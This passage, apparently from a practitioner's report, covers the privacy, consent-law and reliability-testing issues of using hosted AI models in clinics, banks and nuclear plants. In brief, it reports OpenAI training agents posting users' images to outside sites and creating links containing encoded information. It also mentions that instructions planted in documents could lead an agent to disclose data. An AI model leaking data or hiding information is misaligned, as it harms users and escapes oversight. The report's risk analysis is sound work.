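It is unclear where the 30-day copy goes when a customer rents Claude through another company's cloud. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service had to let Amazon send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and human review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also described the required setting as an instruction to share data with the model provider. But Anthropic says the retained data stays within the cloud company's environment. Google Cloud stores its logs in the customer's region but also requires Fable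 5 customers to enable sharing with Anthropic.

These accounts could all be true if Anthropic examines the data where it is stored, but a privacy officer should ask Anthropic and AWS for a written answer rather than guess. Bedrock does have a useful safeguard. If a customer sets retention to "none", AWS blocks any request to a model that requires storage.

### A court order and a leak

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, either under its 30-day deletion schedule or at users' request. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence.

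The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Other API customers were not exempt, so an integrator on standard terms could no longer truthfully promise a clinic that OpenAI would delete patient text within a month. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

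A court can extend a provider's planned retention period in a dispute that has nothing to do with the customer. Zero data retention protected the OpenAI customers who had it because the company had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

The other event concerned the promise about training. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images that ChatGPT users had uploaded to outside image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were unlisted, but anyone with the address could open them. OpenAI got the hosts to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

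The images came from people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI said that it excludes business data from training by default, so such data would not have been involved unless an administrator had opted in. On the evidence so far, the exclusion worked, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI had paused training and expected its review to take months. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents had also created nearly a million links containing encoded information.

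In Case B, the main weakness is that a doctor who finds the clinic's tool slow may photograph a chart and upload it to a personal ChatGPT account. The clinic's contract doesn't cover that account, and OpenAI may train on the image unless the doctor has opted out. A clinic can reduce this risk by blocking consumer accounts on its network, but it also needs to give doctors an approved tool they are willing to use.

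The business exclusion doesn't stop a deployer's own agent from disclosing data it can legitimately read. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills that such disclosure was "certainly plausible". An attacker might cause it by planting instructions in a document, so the risk depends on what the agent is permitted to do.

### American health records

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a clinic give patient data to a company that works on its behalf if the company signs a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the company may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. The company must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. In Case B, the clinic signs with the integrator, and the integrator signs with the model provider. Sending the record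 without both agreements is a violation, even if nothing leaks.

HIPAA doesn't require zero data retention. Anthropic tells customers who use its healthcare setting that they don't also need zero retention, and its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* confirms that they can use the most capable models with 30 days' storage. OpenAI's rules have been changing. A copy of its *Healthcare Addendum* from April 2026 barred patient data from any service that wasn't eligible for zero retention. By November, OpenAI's developer pages allowed some patient data to be retained once OpenAI had set up the customer's account for it. An integrator should check which version of the addendum it signed.

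The provider's signature covers particular products and settings, so it is easy to stray outside the agreement:

- An integrator's developer tests a prompt with a real patient's note in Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers, which Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* excludes.
- A hospital signs with Anthropic but buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where it needs Amazon's agreement instead.
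- The tool uses OpenAI's live web search, which OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover.

HIPAA also generally requires a clinic to disclose only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. Disclosures to health care providers for treatment are exempt, but a software company isn't treating anyone, so the clinic should assume the rule applies. It would be hard to justify sending the company the note about the divorce.

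### Bank records

Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US bank may share customer information with a service provider that needs it to do the bank's work, without giving each customer a chance to refuse. The provider may not reuse the information for its own purposes. Banking regulators expect the bank to do the usual due diligence and to write security duties into the contract. These rules are manageable for most of the data in Case C.

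Disclosing that a suspicious activity report exists can be a crime, and an account history in the prompt may contain an investigator's note that the bank filed one last month. The bank should remove such notes unless its lawyers have established that the provider may receive them as the bank's agent. It should also keep correspondence with its examiners out of the AI agent's search index, because it belongs to the regulator and the bank needs a legal basis to share it.

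European data protection law also requires banks to have a written contract with each company that processes personal data for them. It gives the bank a say over subcontractors and requires a legal basis for transfers outside the European Economic Area. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the contract to name the countries or regions where the supplier stores and processes data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. A "Global" deployment, which may run in any country where the model is available, makes these requirements hard to meet. Some countries also have their own secrecy laws. In Luxembourg, for example, breaking financial secrecy can be a crime.

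### Nuclear records

For the operator in Case A, the citizenship of the provider's staff may matter as much as the location of its machines. The export rule 10 CFR Part 810 controls the transfer of unclassified nuclear technology to other countries and to foreign citizens inside the United States, so letting a foreign engineer in California read a document can count as exporting it to that engineer's country. Some destinations have a general authorisation, but others need specific approval from the Department of Energy, which can take many months.

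The wiring diagram of an ordinary relay may not be controlled, but an assistant that searches all the plant's design records will also have an index of reactor and fuel documents, some of which probably are. A promise to process data in the United States doesn't specify who can open the safety log. Microsoft's promise about its European reviewers has the same gap, because it covers where they work but not their citizenship. Encrypting the text on its way to the provider doesn't solve the problem either, because the service must decrypt it before the model can use it.

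Much stricter rules apply to security plans. The NRC classes details such as guard deployments and alarm layouts as Safeguards Information. Only people who need to know it and have passed a background check may see it, and operators may not process it on a computer that unauthorised people can reach through a network. In practice, this rules out a commercial hosted model. The operator in Case A has to remove such documents before it builds the index. Otherwise, the search tool could return a guard schedule in answer to an unrelated question about door relays.

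### Ways to keep data from the provider

Deployers can send less, move the processing or run their own model. Each option protects against different people.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names and account numbers reaching the provider | Details that still identify someone | Lost information and staff time |
| Private cloud or customer-held logs | The developer's staff reading stored text | Text that the cloud company or safety software processes | Storage, setup and key management |
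| Confidential computing | The machine's operator reading its memory | Anything the approved software writes out | Specialised hardware and fewer models |
| Local open-weight model | Any copy reaching a model provider | Breaches of the deployer's own network | Hardware, engineers and some capability |

Redaction suits Case C best. Software can replace each account number with its own code wherever it appears, so the agent can still trace payments, and the bank keeps the list that links codes to customers. Redaction is less reliable in Case B. HIPAA's standard method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates, but a doctor needs to know whether the patient started lithium last week or ten years ago. Even without those identifiers, a note about a bipolar patient's divorce may identify the patient to anyone in a small town. Redaction does little for Case A, because the engineering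 content itself is sensitive.

A private cloud can keep the deployer's data from the model's developer. Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models in its own environment and doesn't give OpenAI the prompts, but the deployer must then trust Microsoft. A deployer that holds its own logs controls them but must also protect a large new collection of sensitive text. Anthropic doesn't charge for its version of this arrangement, but the deployer's cloud company bills for the storage and data transfers.

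Confidential computing uses chips that encrypt a machine's memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it. Before sending data, the deployer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. This is strong protection against a curious administrator, but it doesn't help if the approved program writes prompts to a safety log. Researchers with physical access have also defeated some of these chips. A deployer should therefore ask what the program stores as well as whether the memory is encrypted.

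Running a model locally, as Diablo Canyon does, is the only way to keep the text away from outside companies altogether. The deployer downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own machines. This requires buying processors, installing security fixes and finding engineers to keep the system running, which is realistic for a large bank or the operator of a nuclear fleet but probably not for a rural clinic.

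A deployer that runs a model locally also gives up some capability, because cloud models are usually more sophisticated, as Mapes and colleagues observed in their Idaho tests. Running a Chinese model locally doesn't send data to China, but American bank examiners already ask about Chinese-developed technology, so a bank may have fewer models to choose from.

Lower capability could seriously handicap an agent that has to outwit fraudsters, but it hardly matters for writing up a knee examination. A clinic that can't run its own model can also trade some capability for privacy with a hosted one. Anthropic still offers zero data retention to eligible customers on its less capable Claude models, and one of those may be good enough to write the note.

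## Telling people and obtaining valid consent

In California, a clinic needs permission from everyone in a conversation to record it. The clinic's contract with the AI provider governs what happens to a patient's words after the clinic records them, but it doesn't give the clinic that permission.

People use the word "consent" for four different permissions:

| Permission | Who must agree | When the law requires it | What can suffice instead |
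|---|---|---|---|
| To record a conversation | One participant or all of them, depending on the place | Before recording starts | Very little where everyone must agree |
| To share data with a provider | The patient or customer | Mainly when the provider will use the data for its own purposes | A proper contract, if the provider only works for the clinic or bank |
| To be treated or served with AI involved | The patient (or a parent) or the customer | Rarely | Ordinary consent to the treatment, plus notice in some states |
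| To let software decide alone | The person affected | In the EU, for decisions with serious effects, if no other exception applies | Necessity for a contract, or a law that allows the decision |

A person can give one permission without giving the others. For example, a patient who signs an ordinary treatment form has agreed to be examined, but not to have the examination recorded.

### One visit under three sets of rules

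Suppose the patient who takes lithium brings a husband along to the clinic in Case B, and the doctor switches on the AI note-taker.

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents, and the doctor is a participant. With the right contracts, HIPAA generally lets the clinic send the recording to the integrator without the patient's permission, because the notes serve treatment and the clinic's own operations. Federal law could therefore allow the clinic to record the whole visit without telling anyone but the doctor, although some records, such as those of many addiction programmes, have stricter rules.

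However, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, one participant's consent doesn't count if the recording is meant to further a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Plaintiffs argue that taking people's conversations to train a commercial model is such a wrong.

California requires every participant in a confidential conversation to agree, so the doctor must ask the patient's husband too. If he arrives late, the doctor has to ask again. The law firm Alston & Bird warns health care companies about relatives and carers for this reason, and adds that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence to a claim about recording. *Most medical groups get patient consent for AI scribes* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a count of 34 states that require one participant's consent and 16 with all-party or mixed rules. A clinic that sees patients by video across state lines would do best to follow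 the strictest rule that applies.

California doesn't require signed consent. Companies can argue that a person agreed by continuing after a clear warning. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* discusses this defence with a case against the bank HSBC. The argument is fairly good for a caller who hears an announcement and stays on the line, but much weaker for a patient who walked past a sign in the waiting room.

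Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the clinic needs a legal basis for handling personal data and a further justification for handling health data. Providing care can serve as both, so the clinic often doesn't need the patient's consent. It may not want to rely on consent, because the patient must be free to refuse and can withdraw it at any time. The clinic still has to tell the patient what it records, why, who receives the recording and how long it is kept. If the integrator wants to train its own product on the recording, that separate purpose needs its own justification.

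National law can be stricter than the GDPR. Germany's criminal code punishes recording private speech without permission, so a German doctor needs the couple's agreement to record them even if the clinic's data protection paperwork is in order.

### The note-taker lawsuits

In November 2025 Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, filed a proposed class action over a July appointment that the clinic had recorded with Abridge's note-taking software. According to KPBS (2025), the complaint alleges that patients got no notice and no chance to refuse, and that Abridge's employees could review the audio. Saucedo discovered the recording by reading the visit note, which included a statement that he had been told about it and had consented. The complaint alleges that the software inserts this statement automatically.

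Saucedo wants damages and a corrected medical record, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's. The complaint cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to the syndicated report on ArcaMax. If each recorded visit counted as one violation, a clinic where ten doctors each record 20 visits a day could be liable for $20 million after 20 working days.

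Reynolds reported in December 2026 that the case was still pending and the allegations unproven. If they are true, the false sentence in the note may hurt Sharp as much as the recording. It would give the plaintiff written evidence and make the rest of the note harder to believe.

Other clinics could easily have the same problem. Reynolds describes a poll of 318 medical group leaders by their trade association, the MGMA, in which 72% said their practices get consent before using AI note-takers and 12% said they don't. One respondent said that staff don't always follow the policy. The MGMA advises practices to turn off any default text about consent and to compare a sample of notes with what actually happened. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* points out that Abridge publishes a script doctors can use to ask for consent. That will make it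 harder for a clinic to blame the integrator if nobody asked.

Patients have since brought a similar case, also pending, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in San Francisco. In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. News of a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio came the same month. In that suit, a parent alleges that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Ohio generally requires only one participant's consent to record, so the alleged training is likely to matter more there than in California.

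### Is the integrator an eavesdropper?

Some California judges treat a software company as a separate listener if it could use the conversation for its own benefit, so an integrator may not succeed in arguing that its note-taker is only the doctor's tool, like a tape recorder. A federal court took that view in February 2025 in a case about Google's call-centre AI. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the "capability" to use the data was enough. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that in August 2025 another judge let a claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose software answered a customer's call to Domino's.

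The plaintiffs suing the meeting note-taker Otter.ai go further, alleging that Otter actually used their conversations to develop its models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes the August 2026 ruling that let the main claims continue. The judge dismissed others, including the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

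At this stage judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so none of these rulings is a finding that a company broke the law. Some suits still fail at this stage, such as one against the dental company Heartland that a court dismissed under federal law in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A clinic's obvious defence is a contract that forbids the integrator to use recordings for its own purposes. Some courts may still treat the integrator as capable of using them, despite that promise.

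These cases matter outside medicine too. In July 2026 a woman sued Granola, whose note-taker had allegedly recorded her in an online meeting although she had never used the product or accepted its terms. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) advises organisations to check whether their tools' default settings expose such people to recording. The plant operator in Case A could face the same problem if an engineer runs a note-taker during a call with the relay's supplier, and so could a bank whose agent phones customers about suspicious payments.

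### Laws that require notice

Recent state laws mostly require organisations to tell people about AI, and only some let people refuse it. Reynolds reports that Rhode Island's law of June 2026 requires notice of AI note-taking and a chance to opt out. Since August, professionals in Louisiana have had to disclose AI transcription aloud before recording, but clinics can decide what to do if a patient objects.

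Illinois is stricter about therapy. A 2025 law requires therapists to get written consent before they record or transcribe a session for AI support. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reported that such recording was becoming more common among mental health professionals.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to say that AI generated them and explain how to reach a person. If the clinic's software automatically warns the lithium patient about ibuprofen, the warning needs that notice. Messages that a licensed professional reads and reviews first are exempt. This exemption sensibly rewards review, but it also lets a doctor remove the notices by only skimming the drafts. Another law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that a licensed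 professional is giving the advice. Neither law is mainly about recording in the exam room, so plaintiffs rely on older privacy statutes, according to Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires American banks to send customers privacy notices. Customers can opt out of some sharing with unaffiliated companies, such as sharing for those companies' marketing. The opt-out doesn't cover the bank's service providers or fraud prevention, so a customer can't use it to keep their account history from the agent in Case C. The notice need not mention AI, and a bank would be wrong to treat a customer's silence as agreement to the use of AI. The OCC's framework for examiners lists notice and consent among the privacy points a bank may consider. Morrison Foerster notes that the bank may revisit these points when the model,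 provider, data or purpose changes.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR limits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is worded as an individual right, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a general ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

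The court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made the ban harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to banks and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If staff at the bank in Case C confirm nearly every hold the agent recommends, the bank should therefore assume that Article 22 could apply.

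Consent would be a poor basis for fraud checks because fraudsters could refuse. The bank would have to rely on a law that authorises the checks or show that the payment contract makes them necessary. Consent would matter much more if the tool in Case B placed medication orders on its own, because automated decisions based on health data generally require explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest.

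These rules are changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even if a person could make them instead. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the restrictions on automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data such as health records.

### What patients understand and want

Patients are less likely to agree to AI documentation when they are told more about it. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a study at the New York health system NYU Langone, found that 81.6% of patients agreed after receiving basic information, but only 55.3% agreed after hearing details about the AI, data storage and the companies involved.

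The same article cites a large evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when staff used standard notices such as signs or a verbal explanation. The New York figures suggest that some of those patients would have answered differently if they had known more, so the low refusal rate may not mean that nearly everyone was happy with the tool.

Patients may worry more about the accuracy of the notes than about privacy. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* sorts by theme the written comments of patients surveyed at an academic medical centre before it introduced the technology. Of 1,330 comments about concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about dislike of being recorded. Of 1,567 comments about benefits, the largest share (41.8%) expressed hope for better contact between people, such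 as a doctor being free to notice a patient's emotions. These are shares of comments, so they don't show how many patients would refuse, but they suggest that a consent talk covering only privacy leaves out what patients most want to know.

Doctors are often poorly prepared for this conversation. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, which combined observation with interviews, found that many doctors struggled to answer questions about where the data went and who could see it. Some avoided introducing the tool during certain visits. None of these studies covers bank customers, who may have different concerns.

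### Is such consent empty?

Consent can be an unreliable safeguard when patients have little choice or information. A patient in pain who is seeing the only doctor in town is unlikely to argue about software. The doctor can't describe the data flows, and the integrator may change them next month. A patient who agrees under those conditions is mostly showing a wish to get on with the visit.

The usual reply is that notice is still useful because people can't refuse, correct or complain about something they don't know about. Saucedo, for example, sued only after a sentence in the note revealed the recording. Notice also requires very little of the clinic, and a few patients use it to refuse.

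Getting a note corrected is harder. HIPAA lets patients see their records and request changes, but the audio that would prove a note wrong may be unavailable. In August 2026 a trial court in Washington state ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no right under the state's medical records law to the recording of a video visit, because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose". Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that medical associations had compared such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes. The comparison is weak when the note is in dispute, because the recording has the patient's own words and handwritten notes give the doctor's version. In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR generally entitles patients to a copy of a recording that the clinic still holds.

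The reply therefore holds only if the clinic has made it practical for patients to refuse and to correct errors. Even then, consent can't make the tool safe. Patients can't judge how often the software leaves out an allergy, and the clinic must still check the note after a patient agrees to be recorded.

In Case B the doctor could say that software is recording, name the company that turns the recording into a draft note, promise to check the draft, and explain that refusing won't affect the patient's care. The clinic has to give doctors time to write notes themselves so that refusing really doesn't affect care. It also needs a visible pause button, because a patient may be comfortable with the recording until the conversation turns to a private subject such as a divorce.

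## Measuring how often the system fails

A clinic that wants to know how often its tool leaves out an allergy has to run the system on many cases, have competent people judge the results, and calculate the share that failed. The provider's published scores can't replace this test, because the provider tested the model without the clinic's records, the integrator's instructions or the allergy list on the doctor's screen. The test is simple in principle, but it takes far more cases than most people expect, because a tool that gets 300 cases right in a row may still fail almost once in every 100.

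### What counts as a failure

A plain accuracy score treats all errors alike. If the tool in Case B misspells a surgeon's name in one note and leaves out the lithium in another, each counts as one error, but only the omission could lead to someone being poisoned. A deployer should therefore write down which harms it will count before seeing any results.

| Case | Failure to count | Cases that belong in the count | Who can judge |
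|---|---|---|---|
| A | The draft finds no adverse effect where there is one | Changes that do have an adverse effect | Engineers who haven't read the draft |
| B | A proposed order could seriously injure the patient | Visits where the tool should or does propose an order | Doctors with the full record |
| C | The agent releases a fraudulent payment | Fraudulent payments that the filters stopped | Bank staff, once the outcome is known |
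| C | The agent makes an honest customer miss a deadline | Honest payments with a deadline | Bank staff, with the customer's account of the loss |

The third column matters as much as the second. If 500 of 10,000 stopped payments are fraudulent, an agent that releases every payment is right 95% of the time but catches no fraud.

The plan also needs a rule for how to count missing answers. The provider's screening may block a toxicologist's legitimate question, and in an emergency department that is a failure even though the model gave no false information.

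### Testing the whole system

The best test cases are drawn at random from the deployer's own past work. The deployer should keep the illegible scans and the visits where three people talked at once, because the tool will encounter such cases in use. The deployer should also withhold part of the set from the integrator. Otherwise the integrator can adjust the tool's instructions until it passes those particular cases, and the score will no longer predict performance on new ones.

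Past decisions used as the standard for scoring a model can be wrong. If an engineer signed an incorrect screening years ago, a model that correctly disagrees with it would be scored as wrong. The results therefore need the same expert review as those of a shadow deployment.

Each test should run through the same search software, instructions, model version and checks that staff will use. In their Idaho tests, Mapes and colleagues sorted the failures of their search-based system into four types:

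- the search returned the wrong document
- the system didn't verify that the source text was accurate
- the model used its own knowledge instead of the retrieved text
- the model made something up

A better model might fix the last two but not the first. To tell them apart, the deployer has to save the retrieved passages with each answer.

It also helps to count failures before and after the ordinary software checks. Suppose the tool proposes a drug to which the patient is allergic, and the clinic's prescribing software raises an alert. The tool has failed, even though the system as a whole worked. If the clinic records only the final result, it won't discover how much it depends on the alert until somebody switches the alert off.

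### What a run without failures proves

If the system fails on an unknown share *p* of cases, it gets all of *n* independent, randomly chosen cases right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would complete 1,000 cases without a failure 37% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. It would complete 3,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time.

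Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call it the 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% means that if the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the system has at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

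The table gives rounded figures calculated in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) for software that acts on demand. The last column shows the matching level in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence | Safety integrity level that starts here |
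|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 4 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 despite one failure, the deployer needs about 4,740 tests, or about 6,300 with two failures. The deployer should choose the number of tests and the permitted failures beforehand, because planning for 3,000 tests and adding more only after a failure gives a system that fails too often a second chance to pass.

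A strict pass mark also rejects some good systems. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 cases, a tool that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

If the system fails a test and the integrator fixes the fault, the corrected system needs a new test run, with the count restarted from zero, on cases the integrator hasn't seen. The earlier clean results came from the old version, and the fix may have broken something else.

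### Comparison with safety equipment

The levels in the table are useful for comparison, but a clinic can't use them to declare its note-writer "level 3". In IEC 61508, a level applies to a complete safety function, such as sensing that a tank is too hot and opening a valve, and software can only be part of that function. The standard also focuses on dangerous failures.

The table's levels apply to functions that act rarely, roughly once a year or less. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead, and even the weakest level allows only about one in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. Ten doctors who each see 20 patients a day produce 200 visits. If the tool proposed a dangerous order once in 10,000 visits, that would happen about every 50 days. A failure rate that sounds like the highest level on one scale would miss the lowest level on the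 other by a factor of more than 80. (This treats the tool as if no doctor checked its proposals.)

Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

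They also asked whether engineers could test a program, repair it and extrapolate from the results. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood treat this paper and another from 1993, by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, as the two canonical works on the problem. Both papers conclude that testing alone can't demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

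Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't rule out useful tests of a hosted model used as an office assistant. A tool that drafts notes shouldn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, and a provider can test thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that about 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their standard if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second.

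The time needed to judge answers limits how many can be tested. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare a note with the recording and the patient's history, checking 30,000 notes takes 5,000 hours, or about three doctors' work for a year. Checking 3,000 notes takes 500 hours, which is a lot for a clinic but manageable for an integrator with many customers. In Case A, the plant may not have 3,000 comparable changes in its files.

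A bank has the advantage of many past payments with known outcomes, but enough of them must be fraudulent. To support a claim that the agent wrongly releases at most 1 in 1,000 fraudulent payments, the bank needs about 3,000 confirmed frauds that the agent correctly stops. If 5% of stopped payments are fraudulent, the bank needs 60,000 stopped payments to get that many frauds.

Testing can therefore support moderate claims, such as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the model is the only safeguard against giving a patient a fatal dose, that rate is far too high, and the deployer needs another safeguard.

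### When the numbers mislead

The formula assumes that cases are independent, that they match future use, that the chance of failure stays constant, and that the judges notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers were putting hours of trouble-free operation into the formula and declaring the software safe. They conclude that this generally doesn't work.

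The assumption that the judges catch every failure is the easiest to quantify. Omissions are hard to spot, since a note that leaves out an allergy can still read well. If the judges catch only 80% of failures, a clean run of 3,000 supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. That is tolerable, but if they catch only 10%, the limit rises to 1 in 100. Planting known errors in the test notes would show roughly what share the judges catch.

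Related errors make the estimate even less reliable. Suppose the bank's 3,000 fraudulent payments came from only 30 criminal campaigns, each using one trick a hundred times. An agent that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it every time, so the bank has really tested the agent on only 30 tricks. If the agent catches all 30, the bank can claim only that the failure rate for new campaigns is below about 1 in 10. Criminals also look for a trick that works and then repeat it, so the failure rate can jump overnight without any change to the agent.

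In Case B, earlier cases can affect later ones, although the formula requires each case to start afresh. The hosted model keeps nothing between requests, but the integrator's software puts earlier notes into later prompts. If the model invents a diagnosis in March, that diagnosis can reappear in April as part of the patient's history and cause more failures.

Deployers often hope to get around these limits by having a second model check the first. A second check is worth having, but the deployer still has to measure how often the pair fails. If each model misses one dangerous order in 100, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000, but that is valid only if the misses are independent. If the second model also misses half of what the first one misses, the combined rate is 1 in 200. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs and letting them vote,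 because experiments had not shown that such programs fail independently. Independence is at least as doubtful for two language models that learned from much the same internet text.

A system can have a good average score and still fail often on rare cases. If one visit in 20 involves a relevant allergy, a test of 3,000 visits contains about 150 of them, and a system that handles them all correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 2% on allergies. If one patient in 500 takes lithium, the test contains about six such cases, and a system that gets all six right could still have a failure rate of up to 39% on them. The clinic should add more of the dangerous cases to the test and report their results separately. If it also includes them in the overall average, it must adjust for how common they really are.

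The way a system is used also changes. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. In their example of why a similar distribution isn't enough, some critical software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never occurs in the operating history, but a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, and software that had never failed starts to fail.

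In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A hosted tool could similarly depend on the provider's misuse filter, which might block questions about poisoning. A clinic that tested the tool only on cases of knee pain wouldn't discover the problem until its first poisoning patient arrived.

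No clinic sees exactly the same mixture of patients twice, so requiring identical inputs would make testing pointless. The clinic should instead estimate how much a new kind of case could add to the failure rate. If it makes up one visit in 500 and the tool fails on half of those, it adds 1 in 1,000, which is as much as the whole limit the clinic had tested for. The clinic should therefore test again before it starts treating children or switches on a web search feature.

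### Different answers to the same question

Developers can remove random choice from a model's answers by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the service always picks the most probable next fragment of text. Many people assume that the model will then give identical answers to the same prompt.

Models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting and receiving 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

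Other customers' traffic caused the variation in the model's output. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts the large number from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The differences in a language model are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

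*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can change the later reasoning and affect accuracy.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. On a smaller model, the best version of the fix raised the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a lower average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A deployer with its own machines can choose to accept that slowdown, but the provider makes that choice for a hosted model.

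Ladkin and Littlewood list determinism among their conditions, but the formula can still be used when answers vary by chance, provided each test draws a new case and the servers run as they do in normal use. However, when answers vary, a single test of a case can easily miss an occasional error. If the tool gets one patient's dose wrong in eight runs out of 1,000, a single test of that patient will pass 99.2% of the time. Running 300 patients ten times each helps to find such unstable cases, but it doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests, because there are still only 300 patients.

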